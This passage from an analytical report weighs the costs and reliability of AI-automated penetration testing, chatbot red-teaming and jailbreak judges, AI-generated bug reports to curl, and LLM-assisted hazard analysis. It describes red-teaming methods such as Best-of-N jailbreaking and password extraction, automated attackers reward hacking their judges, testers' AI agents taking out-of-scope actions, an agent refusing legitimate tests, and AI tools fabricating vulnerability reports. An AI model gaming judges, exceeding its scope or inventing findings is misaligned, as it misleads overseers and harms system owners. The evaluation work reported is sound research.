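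The recorded times also include breaks, because they run from a user's first attempt to the successful one. On one challenge, solving by hand was faster by the median (3.9 minutes, versus 25.8 minutes with automation) but slower by the mean (321 hours, versus 0.6 hours with automation), probably because a few manual users left the challenge and solved it weeks later.

Dreadnode's 2026 paper cites the two success rates as a reason to build AI agents for red-teaming. The rates are weak evidence for this because they come from volunteers who chose their own methods, often wrote their own scripts, and mostly attacked models from 2024 or earlier.

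### NeuroSploit and the junior tester

NeuroSploit is an open-source harness for penetration testing, a program that directs a language model's work. It divides the job among specialized sets of instructions, blocks out-of-bounds actions and requires evidence for each finding. Its developer, dos Santos (2026), tested it on Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a practice network of five Windows machines with deliberate weaknesses, and reported the results in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*. The paper gives costs for three versions of Claude Opus with the harness and for one version without it.

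| Setup | Model fees | Confirmed findings | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 with harness | $72.30 | 27 | $2.68 |
| Opus 4.7 with harness | $89.70 | 29 | $3.09 |
| Opus 4.8 with harness | $112.40 | 31 | $3.63 |
| Opus 4.8 without harness | $148.60 | 18 | $8.26 |

A buyer who compared setups only by cost per finding would choose Opus 4.6 with the harness, which missed more weaknesses than any other setup with the harness. It missed four of the network's 31 planted weaknesses, including one that the paper rates critical. Opus 4.7 found two more for an extra $17.40, or $8.70 each, and Opus 4.8 found another two for an extra $11.35 each.

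Dos Santos assumes that a junior tester charging $150 an hour would need 8 to 16 hours for the same coverage, at a cost of $1,200 to $2,400. That is 10.7 to 21.4 times the $112.40 in fees for Opus 4.8, which the paper reports as 10 to 21 times. No junior tester took part, and the paper cites no source for the hours or the rate. Dos Santos calls the comparison "illustrative rather than definitive" and notes that people also offer judgment and advice on repairs.

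The result depends on both the hourly rate and the amount of human work an automated test requires. The $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used is a salary, which is lower than the rate a client pays. It suits a company with its own testers, while $150 suits one that hires a consultant. NeuroSploit ran unattended in the practice network, where Opus 4.8 took 134 minutes to gain control of all three parts. The owner of a real network might require someone to watch for that whole time, as in Lin and colleagues' study.

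| Assumptions | Human tester | NeuroSploit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 an hour, model fees only (the original) | $1,200–$2,400 | $112 | 10.7–21.4 times |
| $60 an hour, model fees only | $480–$960 | $112 | 4.3–8.5 times |
| $150 an hour, with a watcher | $1,200–$2,400 | $447 | 2.7–5.4 times |
| $60 an hour, with a watcher | $480–$960 | $246 | 1.9–3.9 times |
| $150 an hour, with a watcher and four hours of set-up and checking | $1,200–$2,400 | $1,047 | 1.1–2.3 times |

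The original figure could also be too low, because it is based on a junior tester finding all 31 weaknesses. That is generous, since the professionals in the study by Lin and colleagues each found only a fraction of what the group did. At the higher rate, a junior tester who found 20 weaknesses in 16 hours would cost $120 per finding, 33 times the harness's model fees per finding.

Another company, Horizon3 (2025), published a different human baseline for the same practice network. It announced that its product NodeZero had completed GOAD in 14 minutes, "50x faster" than an expert, who it said typically needs 12 to 16 hours. It gave no source for those hours. Together, the two baselines imply that a junior tester might finish in eight hours while an expert needs at least twelve. But the tasks may differ, since Horizon3 timed how long it took to gain full control of the network, while dos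 Santos wanted a tester to find every planted weakness. A tester can gain full control without finding every weakness, which may also help explain why NodeZero needed 14 minutes and NeuroSploit more than two hours.

GOAD is an easy test for a tool. Its weaknesses are public, so a language model may have been trained on descriptions of them, and it has none of the monitoring software that would interrupt an attack on a company. The tests also began with a working username and password. On a live university network, the agents of Lin and colleagues cost about $30 to $66 in model fees per valid finding, roughly 8 to 18 times as much as NeuroSploit with Opus 4.8. Those agents used older models, so the network does not account for all of the difference.

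### What tool makers can establish

A single case study is enough to show that something is possible, even without a human baseline. An operator tested Llama Scout without writing any code, and NeuroSploit took over a practice network with no human help. Lopez Munoz and colleagues showed that PyRIT could extract the password from a chatbot in the first four of the ten levels of Gandalf, an online game.

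Makers see many more runs than their customers do, so they are also well placed to report where their tools fail. Such reports are more useful to a buyer than a speed-up with no measured baseline. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that Dreadnode's agent sometimes refuses to set up a legitimate test because its underlying model classifies the request as harmful, which is why the company used Kimi for the Llama Scout study. He also said that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning and on new kinds of system that few people have attacked.

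Throughput is easy to measure and useful for planning. Dreadnode's agent made about 43 attempts a minute, including the time to write each one and judge the reply. At that rate, a test the size of AILuminate's official set of 12,000 prompts would take under five hours. The actual time would depend on how quickly the target replies and how many requests its owner allows.

Model fees are similarly straightforward. NeuroSploit's fees ranged from $71.50 to $124.80 a run across nine models. Dos Santos also reports token counts, from 11.6 million to 20.8 million, so readers can recalculate the cost when prices change. These fees cover only the machine's share of the work and are often small compared with the wages of the people involved.

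The best-supported saving in the NeuroSploit paper comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with and without the harness. Each setup attacked the same network, GOAD, three times, and the harness reduced the cost per finding by 56 percent while raising the number of findings from 18 to 31. Part of the gain presumably comes from written instructions, available only with the harness, for exactly the kinds of weakness GOAD contains. But the baseline was measured, because each run without the harness costs only another $150 or so. Measuring a human baseline would have cost more, but not prohibitively so, since three junior testers working for 16 hours each would have cost $7,200 at the paper's own rate.

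## The work of checking what automated testers report

An automated penetration test that costs about $100 in model fees is cheap to repeat, and a system that attacks chatbots can flag more replies in an afternoon than a team can read in a week. Someone still has to check whether the failures are real and repeatable, and keep the software away from systems outside the test. In the invented campaign, judging took five times as long once attacks became cheap.

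### Repeated runs against one target

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) reports 400 automated penetration tests, 100 for each of four AI models. Every test targeted the same kind of server, with deliberate weaknesses in three services. Each run began with the same instructions, which described the job as an authorized test and listed its stages. A control program carried out the model's commands, returned the results and prompted the model to move on when it got stuck. A run normally lasted until the model declared the job finished, up to a limit of 25 steps.

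| Model | Runs that exploited all three services | One or two | None | Distinct paths in 100 runs | Running time per full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 7 | 8 | 48 | 9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 8 | 31 | 28 | 7 minutes |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 44 | 0 | 98 | 22 minutes |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 54 | 21 | 69 | 13 minutes |

These are small or older models, so their success rates are a poor guide to current systems. The variation between runs is more useful. Gemini's true success rate is much higher than GPT-4o-mini's, but a single run of each would have given the same result 54 percent of the time. Gemini would have done better 37 percent of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 8 percent of the time.

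Studies of this kind typically report between one and ten runs per model, according to a survey that Erdem cites. If five runs out of ten succeed, the 95 percent interval for the true success rate is 24 to 76 percent. With 50 successes out of 100, it narrows to 40 to 60 percent. The AI's solo run in the trial by Yu and colleagues might produce far more or far fewer findings if it were repeated.

A buyer can allow for this by working out how many runs it takes to be fairly sure of a result, then multiplying the price per run by that number. If runs are independent, GPT-4o-mini needs four for a 95 percent chance of at least one full success, and Qwen needs eleven. Though Qwen succeeded less than half as often as GPT-4o-mini, it took less time per full success because its runs were much shorter.

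The figure for Claude needs correcting because an outage at Anthropic cut short 39 of its 100 runs, and the control program recorded the error messages as refusals. An early draft of the paper therefore said that Claude refused 42 percent of the time. Erdem rechecked the logs and found that all 91 recorded refusals were the same message about an overloaded server. All 58 runs without such an error ended in full exploitation. The draft would have led readers to think Claude was the most cautious of the four attackers, when it may well have been the most effective.

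GPT-4o-mini's runs went through the stages of the attack in 98 different orders, so the server's owner could predict little about the next run from a report on a single one. Its runs were also longer than the other models', which gave them more chances to diverge. But all of these orders led to the same three services, so the variety doesn't show that the model would find a wider range of weaknesses on an unfamiliar network.

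The ranking also depends on what the test counts as success. Gemini ranked first, but it would have ranked last if the goal had been to read a file of login details, which it did in only two of its 100 runs. Qwen did so in 60.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose an automated red-teamer makes 10,000 attempts on a chatbot, and 100 of them (1 percent) succeed. A model judge then reads all the replies. It flags 95 percent of the successes (its sensitivity) and passes 95 percent of the harmless replies (its specificity).

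| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless replies | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged replies (16 percent) are real successes, because there are so many more harmless replies for the judge to get wrong. A person would need 49 hours to sort the flagged replies at five minutes each. Raising the specificity to 99.5 percent would cut the false alarms to about 50, while raising the sensitivity to 100 percent would add only five real successes. When successes are rare, a developer who wants to save reviewers' time should therefore reduce false alarms first.

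The error distorts the results more when a tester counts a scenario as broken if any attempt on it succeeds. At this false alarm rate, a perfectly safe system would appear to fail 99.4 percent of scenarios with 100 attempts each, because the judge would wrongly flag at least one reply in each of them.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported success rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it flags. In the example, the expected reported rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 5.9 percent.

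A tester who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to calculate the true rate as (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR). This doesn't identify which 95 replies are real, though, and when successes are rare, the result is sensitive to small errors in those rates. If the tester took the FPR to be 5.9 percent instead of 5, the estimated success rate would be zero.

The same formula explains how a judge can make one system look safer than another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80 percent of each system's replies. But it reports an attack success rate of 46 percent for the first and 60 percent for the second, because it misses more real failures on the first and raises more false alarms on the second. The researchers recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

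### Model judges compared with people

Real judges often do worse than the one in the example. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four of them on 596 replies that had each been labeled by three people. At least two of the three considered about 270 of the replies (45 percent) harmful. One judge was a classifier trained for the task, and the other three were small general-purpose models given a short instruction.

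| Judge | Precision (share of flags that were right) | Recall (share of harmful replies flagged) | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The judges all scored the same replies, so a developer could report a success rate of 3 or 53 percent just by changing the judge. Gao didn't tune the instructions, and better prompts or larger models would probably miss less.

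Gao suggests correcting a reported rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this lowers the rate from 53 percent to about 44, close to the true figure. But precision depends on how common real successes are. The classifier flagged about 16 percent of the harmless replies in this set. If it did the same in a campaign where only 1 percent of attempts worked, its precision would fall from 84 to 6 percent. A tester who multiplied by 0.84 would then report a success rate of 14 percent. Testers should therefore estimate precision from a human-labeled sample of the campaign itself.

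*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) comes closer to the conditions of a real campaign. It collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from several kinds of attack on four open models. People considered 1,437 of them (22 percent) harmful, even though they counted partial compliance as harmful when the information was wrong. They did not label replies that the judge had not flagged, so the study can't show how many harmful replies the judge missed.

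Four other judges then assessed a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average did only slightly better than chance. This is partly because one judge had already flagged all of these replies, rightly or wrongly, and the sample left out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result is still a fair warning, because reviewers spend their time on flagged replies.

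Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. A second judge with the same error rates but independent mistakes would cut the 495 false alarms in the example to about 25. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, however, judges tended to fail on the same replies, and on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Agreement among four out of five models, which the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence required, is therefore weaker confirmation than four independent opinions would be.

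Larger models make similar mistakes. In an audit for *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, two people labeled 240 replies and settled their disagreements. They considered 132 of the replies clearly safe or clearly harmful. GPT-4o agreed with them on 103 of those (78 percent), and Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, agreed on 102. The sample deliberately included many replies on which automatic judges disagreed, so the usual error rate should be lower.

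Unreliable automated judges remain a problem in work from late 2026. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that its judge, WildGuard, labeled many refusals as compliance but few compliant replies as refusals. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) used the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash and warned that its figures were "completely dependent on the choice of classifier".

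### Higher scores without a real break

Judges' errors matter more when an attacker learns from their scores. An automated attacker that is rewarded whenever the judge flags a reply can earn more reward by finding replies that the judge wrongly flags, even if the target's defenses hold. Nasr and colleagues encountered this form of reward hacking in their own tests and concluded from it that automated judges can be unreliable.

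An attack can benefit from a judge's errors even if it involves no learning. Best-of-N, one method in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, makes up to 10,000 attempts at a request, with small random changes to the wording, and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. With so many attempts, the judge is likely to make at least one mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after a correction for the judge's precision. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

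It also followed attacks as they refined their prompts, including one that used a judge's feedback to do so. People didn't find the later replies consistently more harmful than the early ones. The sample contained only replies that a judge had already flagged, which may hide some of the improvement.

A judge can read every reply correctly and still count the wrong thing if nobody has defined a violation. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Answering would clearly break the rules for only one of the prompts, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Yet the earlier study had reported a success rate of over 80 percent in this category on two OpenAI models. Testers can avoid this problem by agreeing on written criteria, with examples of borderline cases, before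 the test. Agreeing afterward is harder because everyone can see which definition gives the better result.

### curl and the people who receive the reports

When the tester doesn't own the system, much of the checking falls to the owner. The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. The curl project used to pay bounties for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, showed in a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that many of the reports people produced with AI were made up. One described a crash in a function that didn't exist.

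The Linux news site LWN recounts what Stenberg tried. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026, curl ended the bounty.

curl also stopped taking reports through HackerOne, a platform for handling them, but returned there on March 1 without the reward, as Stenberg announced in *curl security moves again*. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that the fictional reports have been practically gone since spring, although every one of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months involved AI. Ending the bounty removed one reason to send bad reports, but the models also improved, and the timing doesn't show how much each change contributed.

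Checking reports has become more work as their quality and number have risen. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg says reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024, more than one a day, and calls their quality "way higher than ever before". By late October there were about ten a day, and sorting them took up most of his week, according to his weekly email of October 24, 2026. In his talk, he says each report takes hours to days to check, and good ones take longer. Even at two hours each, ten reports a day would be full-time work for two and a half people.

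curl responded by moving all reports of low or medium severity into the open from October 26, so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws before a repair reaches users. The flood of reports therefore had a cost in security as well as time.

In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks important open-source software, reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the curl team's verdicts.

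| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five identified a vulnerability. Its precision therefore depends on which count is used. It also depends on curl's criteria for a vulnerability, and the team had recently raised its requirements for low-severity ones. The change proposed in the report that was completely wrong would have created the weakness the report described.

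Anthropic paid for the scan, and curl's maintainers sorted the reports. At two hours per report, they would have spent 90 hours on the 45 reports, or 18 hours for each confirmed vulnerability. They also had to write most of the fixes, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed two weeks after the reports arrived. Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

### How far automated checking has improved

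Supporters of automated testing can reply that software is taking over the checking too, and curl's experience partly supports this. AI tools now often produce a working demonstration of the fault, which used to be difficult. A maintainer can run the demonstration instead of arguing about whether the problem exists, which probably helps explain why so few of the 45 reports were baseless.

Reports can be even better when skilled people check them before sending them. Over about a year, engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 vulnerabilities that the curl project confirmed and published, more than any other group or person has found in curl. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) attributes this to detailed and accurate findings "backed up by a team of skilled humans". The engineers spent a lot of time on the work, so Aisle's success is better evidence for having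 people work with AI than for removing them from the process.

A demonstration proves that a fault occurs, but not that it would harm anyone. Many recent reports to curl depend on strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. Stenberg finds that AI tools are still bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities and rating their severity, and that human reporters have the same trouble.

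Automated checking should help most where a program can detect the failure. For example, logs can show whether an agent sent a forbidden email or a server disclosed a secret file. It takes judgment to decide whether a chatbot's answer about chemistry would help someone cause harm, and a second model asked to assess it may repeat the first model's mistake.

### The cost of containment

An automated penetration tester must be able to attack computers, so its operators have to keep it away from those outside the test. Some of this work is preparation. For example, Erdem used a server isolated from any production system and a control program that blocked about 14 kinds of dangerous command.

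Part of the checking work is supervision, which added a lot to the cost of the agents that Lin and colleagues tested. It would have added less to Erdem's 400 short runs, which took about 46 hours. At $60 an hour, watching them all would have cost about $2,700, or $7 a run.

Operators also have to stop one run from affecting the next. In Erdem's study, a scanning tool kept its results between runs, so 398 of the 400 runs started with information from an earlier one. Erdem estimates that this saved only 5 to 30 seconds per run. On a larger network, an agent could use access left open by a previous run and be credited with a new success. Rebuilding the target before each run prevents this but takes time that a simple count of attack minutes doesn't include.

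Instructions alone don't keep a test within its limits. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, testers with AI took 505 out-of-scope actions. If a network owner spent ten minutes checking each one, it would take 84 hours, more than half the 160 hours that those testers worked. Checking them in batches would be quicker, since a few people took most of these actions.

An automated tester that escaped onto someone else's system would cost much more, and even if this is unlikely, its expected cost can exceed the model fees. Suppose one run in 1,000 reaches a real system by mistake, and investigating the incident, repairing the damage and notifying the owner costs $50,000. This adds $50 to the expected cost of every run, and a series of 400 runs has a 33 percent chance of at least one such incident. Completing 400 runs without an incident offers little reassurance, because that result would still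 be consistent with a rate of about one in 130.

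## Hazard analysis and simulated hazard testing in engineering

An engineer who suspects that a reactor could rupture has to argue from drawings, often before anyone has built the plant, whereas a penetration tester can prove that a weakness is real by breaking in. Language models can now draft much of the engineer's written analysis, and simulators can run situations that are too rare or too dangerous to stage. People claim large savings for both. In simulation, "more efficient" has an exact statistical meaning, but claims about written analysis are often based on someone's estimate of the hours it takes.

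### Three methods of hazard analysis

In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team goes through the drawings of a process plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, a pipe carried no flow or the pressure in a tank rose too high. For each deviation, the team records the causes, consequences and safeguards in a worksheet.

In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw the control loops that run the system, and ask when each control action would be unsafe because it is missing, unwanted, mistimed or of the wrong length. They then work out how each unsafe action could occur, including when every component works as designed.

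In HARA (hazard analysis and risk assessment), part of the car safety standard ISO 26262, engineers rate a malfunction, such as unintended acceleration, in many driving situations for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily people can avoid harm). A lookup table converts the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, where D is the strictest, or into QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough.

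Hazard analysis takes a lot of skilled labor. According to Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, a HARA typically needs expert workshops and several review cycles. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a small system with five components and 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions, four for each action, and 320 scenarios that lead to them. Their software requests 50 items per prompt, so a model could draft all 400 in eight prompts. An engineer then reviews the items and dismisses the wrong ones, which would take about 33 hours at five minutes per item reviewed. Drafting by machine costs almost nothing, so the saving depends on how long the review takes and how many of the drafted items are kept.

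### Two claims of time saved

*Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models*, a December 2025 webinar from the process safety consultancy Kenexis, claims that a language model can cut the time for a HAZOP study by over 50 percent. The model turns a transcript of the team's meeting into the written record. It doesn't look for hazards itself, so any hazard the team overlooks will also be missing from the record.

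The claim comes from one comparison between a conventional study and an AI-assisted one, and the announcement does not give the hours spent on either. A single pair of studies cannot separate the effect of the tool from differences between the teams or the plants. If both studies covered the same plant, the second may have benefited from the first.

The labor saved also depends on whose time fell by half. Suppose six people meet for 20 hours and the leader then spends 25 hours writing up the results. If the model cuts the writing to two hours, the study takes 22 hours instead of 45, a saving of 51 percent. But labor falls only from 145 to 122 person-hours, or 16 percent, because most of it goes into the meetings. Kenexis says that meetings became shorter too, which would save much more labor, since each hour cut from a meeting saves six person-hours.

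*Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) covers four kinds of machine and gives times in minutes for two of them. An engineer asked the free version of ChatGPT to identify hazards, estimate the risks and suggest a performance level (the required reliability of a safety function, from a to e). Experts then compared the answers with levels in a published report from Germany's statutory accident insurers.

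| Machine | Time with ChatGPT | Time by hand | Performance levels compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorized gate | 30 minutes | 1 hour | One too high at first, then corrected |
| Transport vehicle | About 35 minutes | About 90 minutes | Correct at first for collisions with workers, then too low |
| Weaving machine | 50% less than by hand | No figure | Correct |
| Printing press | "Significantly" less | No figure | All three correct at first, then one too low |

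Iyenghar describes the times for the gate as estimates that assume average expertise, and doesn't say who timed the work or how. Iyenghar defines time efficiency as the time ChatGPT takes to generate its output compared with the time experts take by hand. ChatGPT can write an answer in about a minute, so the 30 minutes must include some human work, but it's unclear whether they include the experts' review. Iyenghar also calculates a saving of €3,000 per analyst on a project with 40 hazards, assuming the work falls from 50 hours to 20. That is a 60 percent reduction, the top of the study's reported range of 30 to 60 percent. At 30 percent, the saving would be €1,500.

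The study's accuracy results are even harder to interpret. The prompt for the gate instructed ChatGPT to focus on crushing and shearing, the two hazards in the reference, and the prompt for the printing press described all three of the reference's safety functions. ChatGPT therefore didn't have to discover the main hazards, and its near-complete coverage is weak evidence of what it would find unaided. The experts also kept giving feedback until the output matched the reference, so the final agreement of 100 percent was inevitable. On a real project, experts wouldn't have the reference answers, so they wouldn't know when to stop giving feedback.

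The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Iyenghar uses this comparison to warn about ChatGPT, and it also applies to the study's own prompts. The experts who rated the tool came from the safety company that employed Iyenghar, and they gave it 4.95 out of 5 for time efficiency.

The second prompt asked ChatGPT to reconsider the risks with certain protective measures in place. ChatGPT then lowered a correct level for both the transport vehicle and the printing press, which would have led to less reliable safeguards. An expert caught both errors, but a company that skipped the review to save time would have kept them.

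### Agreement with an expert worksheet

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini) analyse the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments without human help. Each model produced worksheets dozens of pages long, and the researchers compared these with one that experts had prepared.

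All four models scored above 86 percent for similarity to the experts' worksheet, yet only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid. Two worksheets can score as similar because they use the same vocabulary and layout. "High pressure because the outlet valve is closed" and "high pressure because the outlet valve is open" differ by one word, but at most one of them is likely to be a real hazard. The models mostly proposed procedural safeguards, such as instructions to operators, and few of the physical protections that an engineer would also consider.

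Lee and colleagues report a computing cost as low as 1.1 cents per worksheet, but checking the scenarios costs far more. Gemini produced the most, about 34 per worksheet. If an engineer spent five minutes on each, the check would take almost three hours and leave between 7 and 13 valid scenarios, which is 13 to 26 minutes per valid scenario. An experienced team might think of them in less time.

Agreement with experts is also a weak measure because a tool gets no credit for finding a hazard the experts missed. Suppose a plant has 100 real hazards and the experts' worksheet lists 80 of them. One tool reproduces the worksheet exactly, and a better tool lists the same 80 plus ten that the experts missed. The usual score, F1, combines precision and recall. If both are calculated as if the worksheet were complete, the first tool scores 1.0 and the better tool scores about 0.94.

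| | Tool that reproduces the worksheet | Tool that finds ten more |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards found, out of 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Precision against the worksheet | 100% | 89% |
| Recall against the worksheet | 100% | 100% |
| F1 | 100% | 94% |

Scoring the tools by their agreement with the experts' worksheet gives the better tool the lower score, because the ten hazards it found that the experts missed count as false alarms. A tool that scored 100 percent would leave the plant no safer than the worksheet did. Agreement is therefore a reasonable measure of whether a tool can replace an expert's routine work, but not of whether it makes an analysis more complete, which is the main reason to add a tool to an existing team.

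Experts can avoid this problem by judging each item on its merits. In *AI-assisted HAZOP* (2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues used a series of prompts with worked examples to produce a HAZOP of a portable water production system. People who knew the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. None of these criteria measures time, so the study is better suited to assessing quality than time savings.

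In this kind of review, reviewers can credit a tool for finding a new hazard, but they're not as good at noticing hazards it missed. They can read every line of a worksheet and still not think of one that should be there, especially if the worksheet is long and looks thorough. A harder test would be to give the tool the original drawings of plants that later had accidents and see whether it lists the causes. The tool's developers would have to make sure the accident reports weren't in the model's training data.

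### STPA with and without an expert

Early experiments with STPA used weak models, but they show which parts of the work were hard. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a water heater, such as whether opening a valve too early could make the water dangerously hot. Both were experienced in STPA and judged the replies themselves. They found something correct and useful in 64 percent of the replies and something wrong in 59 percent. Wrong statements made up 11 percent of the text for the simplest heater and 36 percent for the most complex, which still had only a few valves and a heat exchanger.

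*Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a presentation about a communications satellite, reports that ChatGPT couldn't produce any hazards that met the STPA handbook's definition. ChatGPT instead listed faults, such as a processor failing to carry out commands. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss. Starting from broken parts defeats much of the method's purpose, which is to find accidents in which nothing breaks.

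Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested how much an expert's involvement matters. They used ChatGPT to find unsafe control actions for a car's automatic emergency brake and for a system that manages electricity demand, and compared the results with analyses that human experts had already published. They tried three ways of working:

- With a single request for the whole analysis, ChatGPT found some new unsafe actions but missed some that the human experts had found.
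- With a separate request for each step and no review in between, it found everything in the published analyses and more.
- With experts who studied each answer before asking the next question, it found the most.

This design partly avoids the problem with expert worksheets, because experts also judged whether the additional actions were correct. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ChatGPT, because the experts in the third arrangement contributed their own knowledge and time, and already had a published answer for the systems they worked on. A fair comparison would give another team the same number of hours without ChatGPT.

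Qi and colleagues rated the time each way of using ChatGPT took only as low, middle or high, based on the number of exchanges and how much work the experts did on each. They rated the single request low and the most thorough arrangement high. The fastest way therefore left hazards out, and the study gives no evidence that the best one saved time over an ordinary analysis.

Wording the request in STPA's own terms involved a similar trade-off. Compared with following general prompt-writing advice, it raised the share of correct answers by six percentage points but produced 1.5 fewer correct unsafe actions per control action. An engineer who wants less to check would prefer the specialized prompt, while one more worried about omissions would accept the general prompt's extra errors. The study stopped at identifying unsafe control actions and didn't test the search for their causes.

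In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini work alone, using STPA and FRAM, a method that traces how ordinary variation in one activity affects others. The models produced a lot of information quickly, and ChatGPT generally did better than Gemini. But both failed to consider the system as a whole or to build on their answers to earlier prompts. This is a serious problem when using STPA, because each unsafe action has to connect to a hazard from an earlier step. If the connections are missing, an engineer has to rebuild them, which could use up the time the model saved.

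### Rating the risk of a vehicle malfunction

Newer models write fluent hazard descriptions but still have trouble rating the risk. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 HARA cases from industrial projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,000 of the cases, giving each model three similar cases as examples. Certified engineers provided the reference answers. The study measured accuracy but not time.

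GPT-5.5 chose the right safety level in 42 percent of cases. QM is the most common answer, so a model can achieve fairly high accuracy by choosing it often. Wu and colleagues therefore also averaged the F1 scores for each level, which gives rare levels the same weight as common ones. The best model scored 0.26 out of 1. A few simple rules, such as assuming severe injuries whenever a pedestrian is involved, scored 0.17 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Two engineers who independently reviewed the reference answers agreed on about 90 percent of them, so expert disagreement explains only a small part of the gap between the models' answers and the reference answers.

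The models underrated hazards much more often when asked to write out their reasoning. Among cases that the engineers had rated A, B or C, the models chose QM 15 percent of the time without written reasoning and 41 percent of the time with it. This error is dangerous because, if nobody caught it, the design team would drop the special safety requirements for those cases.

Controllability was the hardest factor to rate. In one case, a car slows down from 40 km/h as someone crosses the road 33 meters ahead. The engineers rated this as easy to control, which gave level B. A model rated it as hard to control, which raised the level to D. That error is safe but expensive, because the manufacturer would have to meet the strictest requirements unnecessarily.

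The models were much better at naming the people at risk, with scores close to 1, than at describing how the accident would happen, where the best score was 0.2. Wu and colleagues attribute many of the errors to missing context, such as bends, slippery surfaces and poor visibility. But the reference answers may be part of the problem. In one example, the engineers' answer mentions a downhill road and the model loses credit for omitting such details, although the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope. The engineers presumably knew about the slope from the original project, but a model or a newly hired engineer given only the scenario wouldn't have that information.

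These results support using a model to write first drafts of the descriptions and leaving the ratings to engineers. The time saved would depend on how a company divides its hours between the two tasks, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

AI-assisted safety tools also need safeguards. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to such tools and found hazards such as reports issued with unresolved errors, results attributed to the wrong version of the model, and system descriptions altered to steer the analysis. Each hazard needs a control, and any estimate of what the tool saves should include the work of building and maintaining those controls.

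### How many trials a rare event needs

Simulated testing estimates how often a system fails. One method is more efficient than another if it needs fewer trials to reach the same precision.

Suppose each trial is a simulated car trip that ends in a crash with probability p. After n independent trips, the tester estimates p as the number of crashes divided by n. The standard error of this estimate, which is its typical distance from the true value, is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, e. For a rare event, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, so e ≈ 1 ÷ √(np). Solving for n gives:

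n ≈ 1 ÷ (p × e²)

If one trip in a million ends in a crash and the tester wants a relative error of 10 percent, the tester needs 1 ÷ (0.000001 × 0.1²), or 100 million, trips. These would produce about 100 crashes, a count that typically varies by about ten. At one second per trip, a single computer would need more than three years.

Halving the error takes four times as many trips. An error of 10 percent means the estimate falls within 10 percent of the truth only about two-thirds of the time. For it to fall that close 95 percent of the time, the tester would need about 384 million trips.

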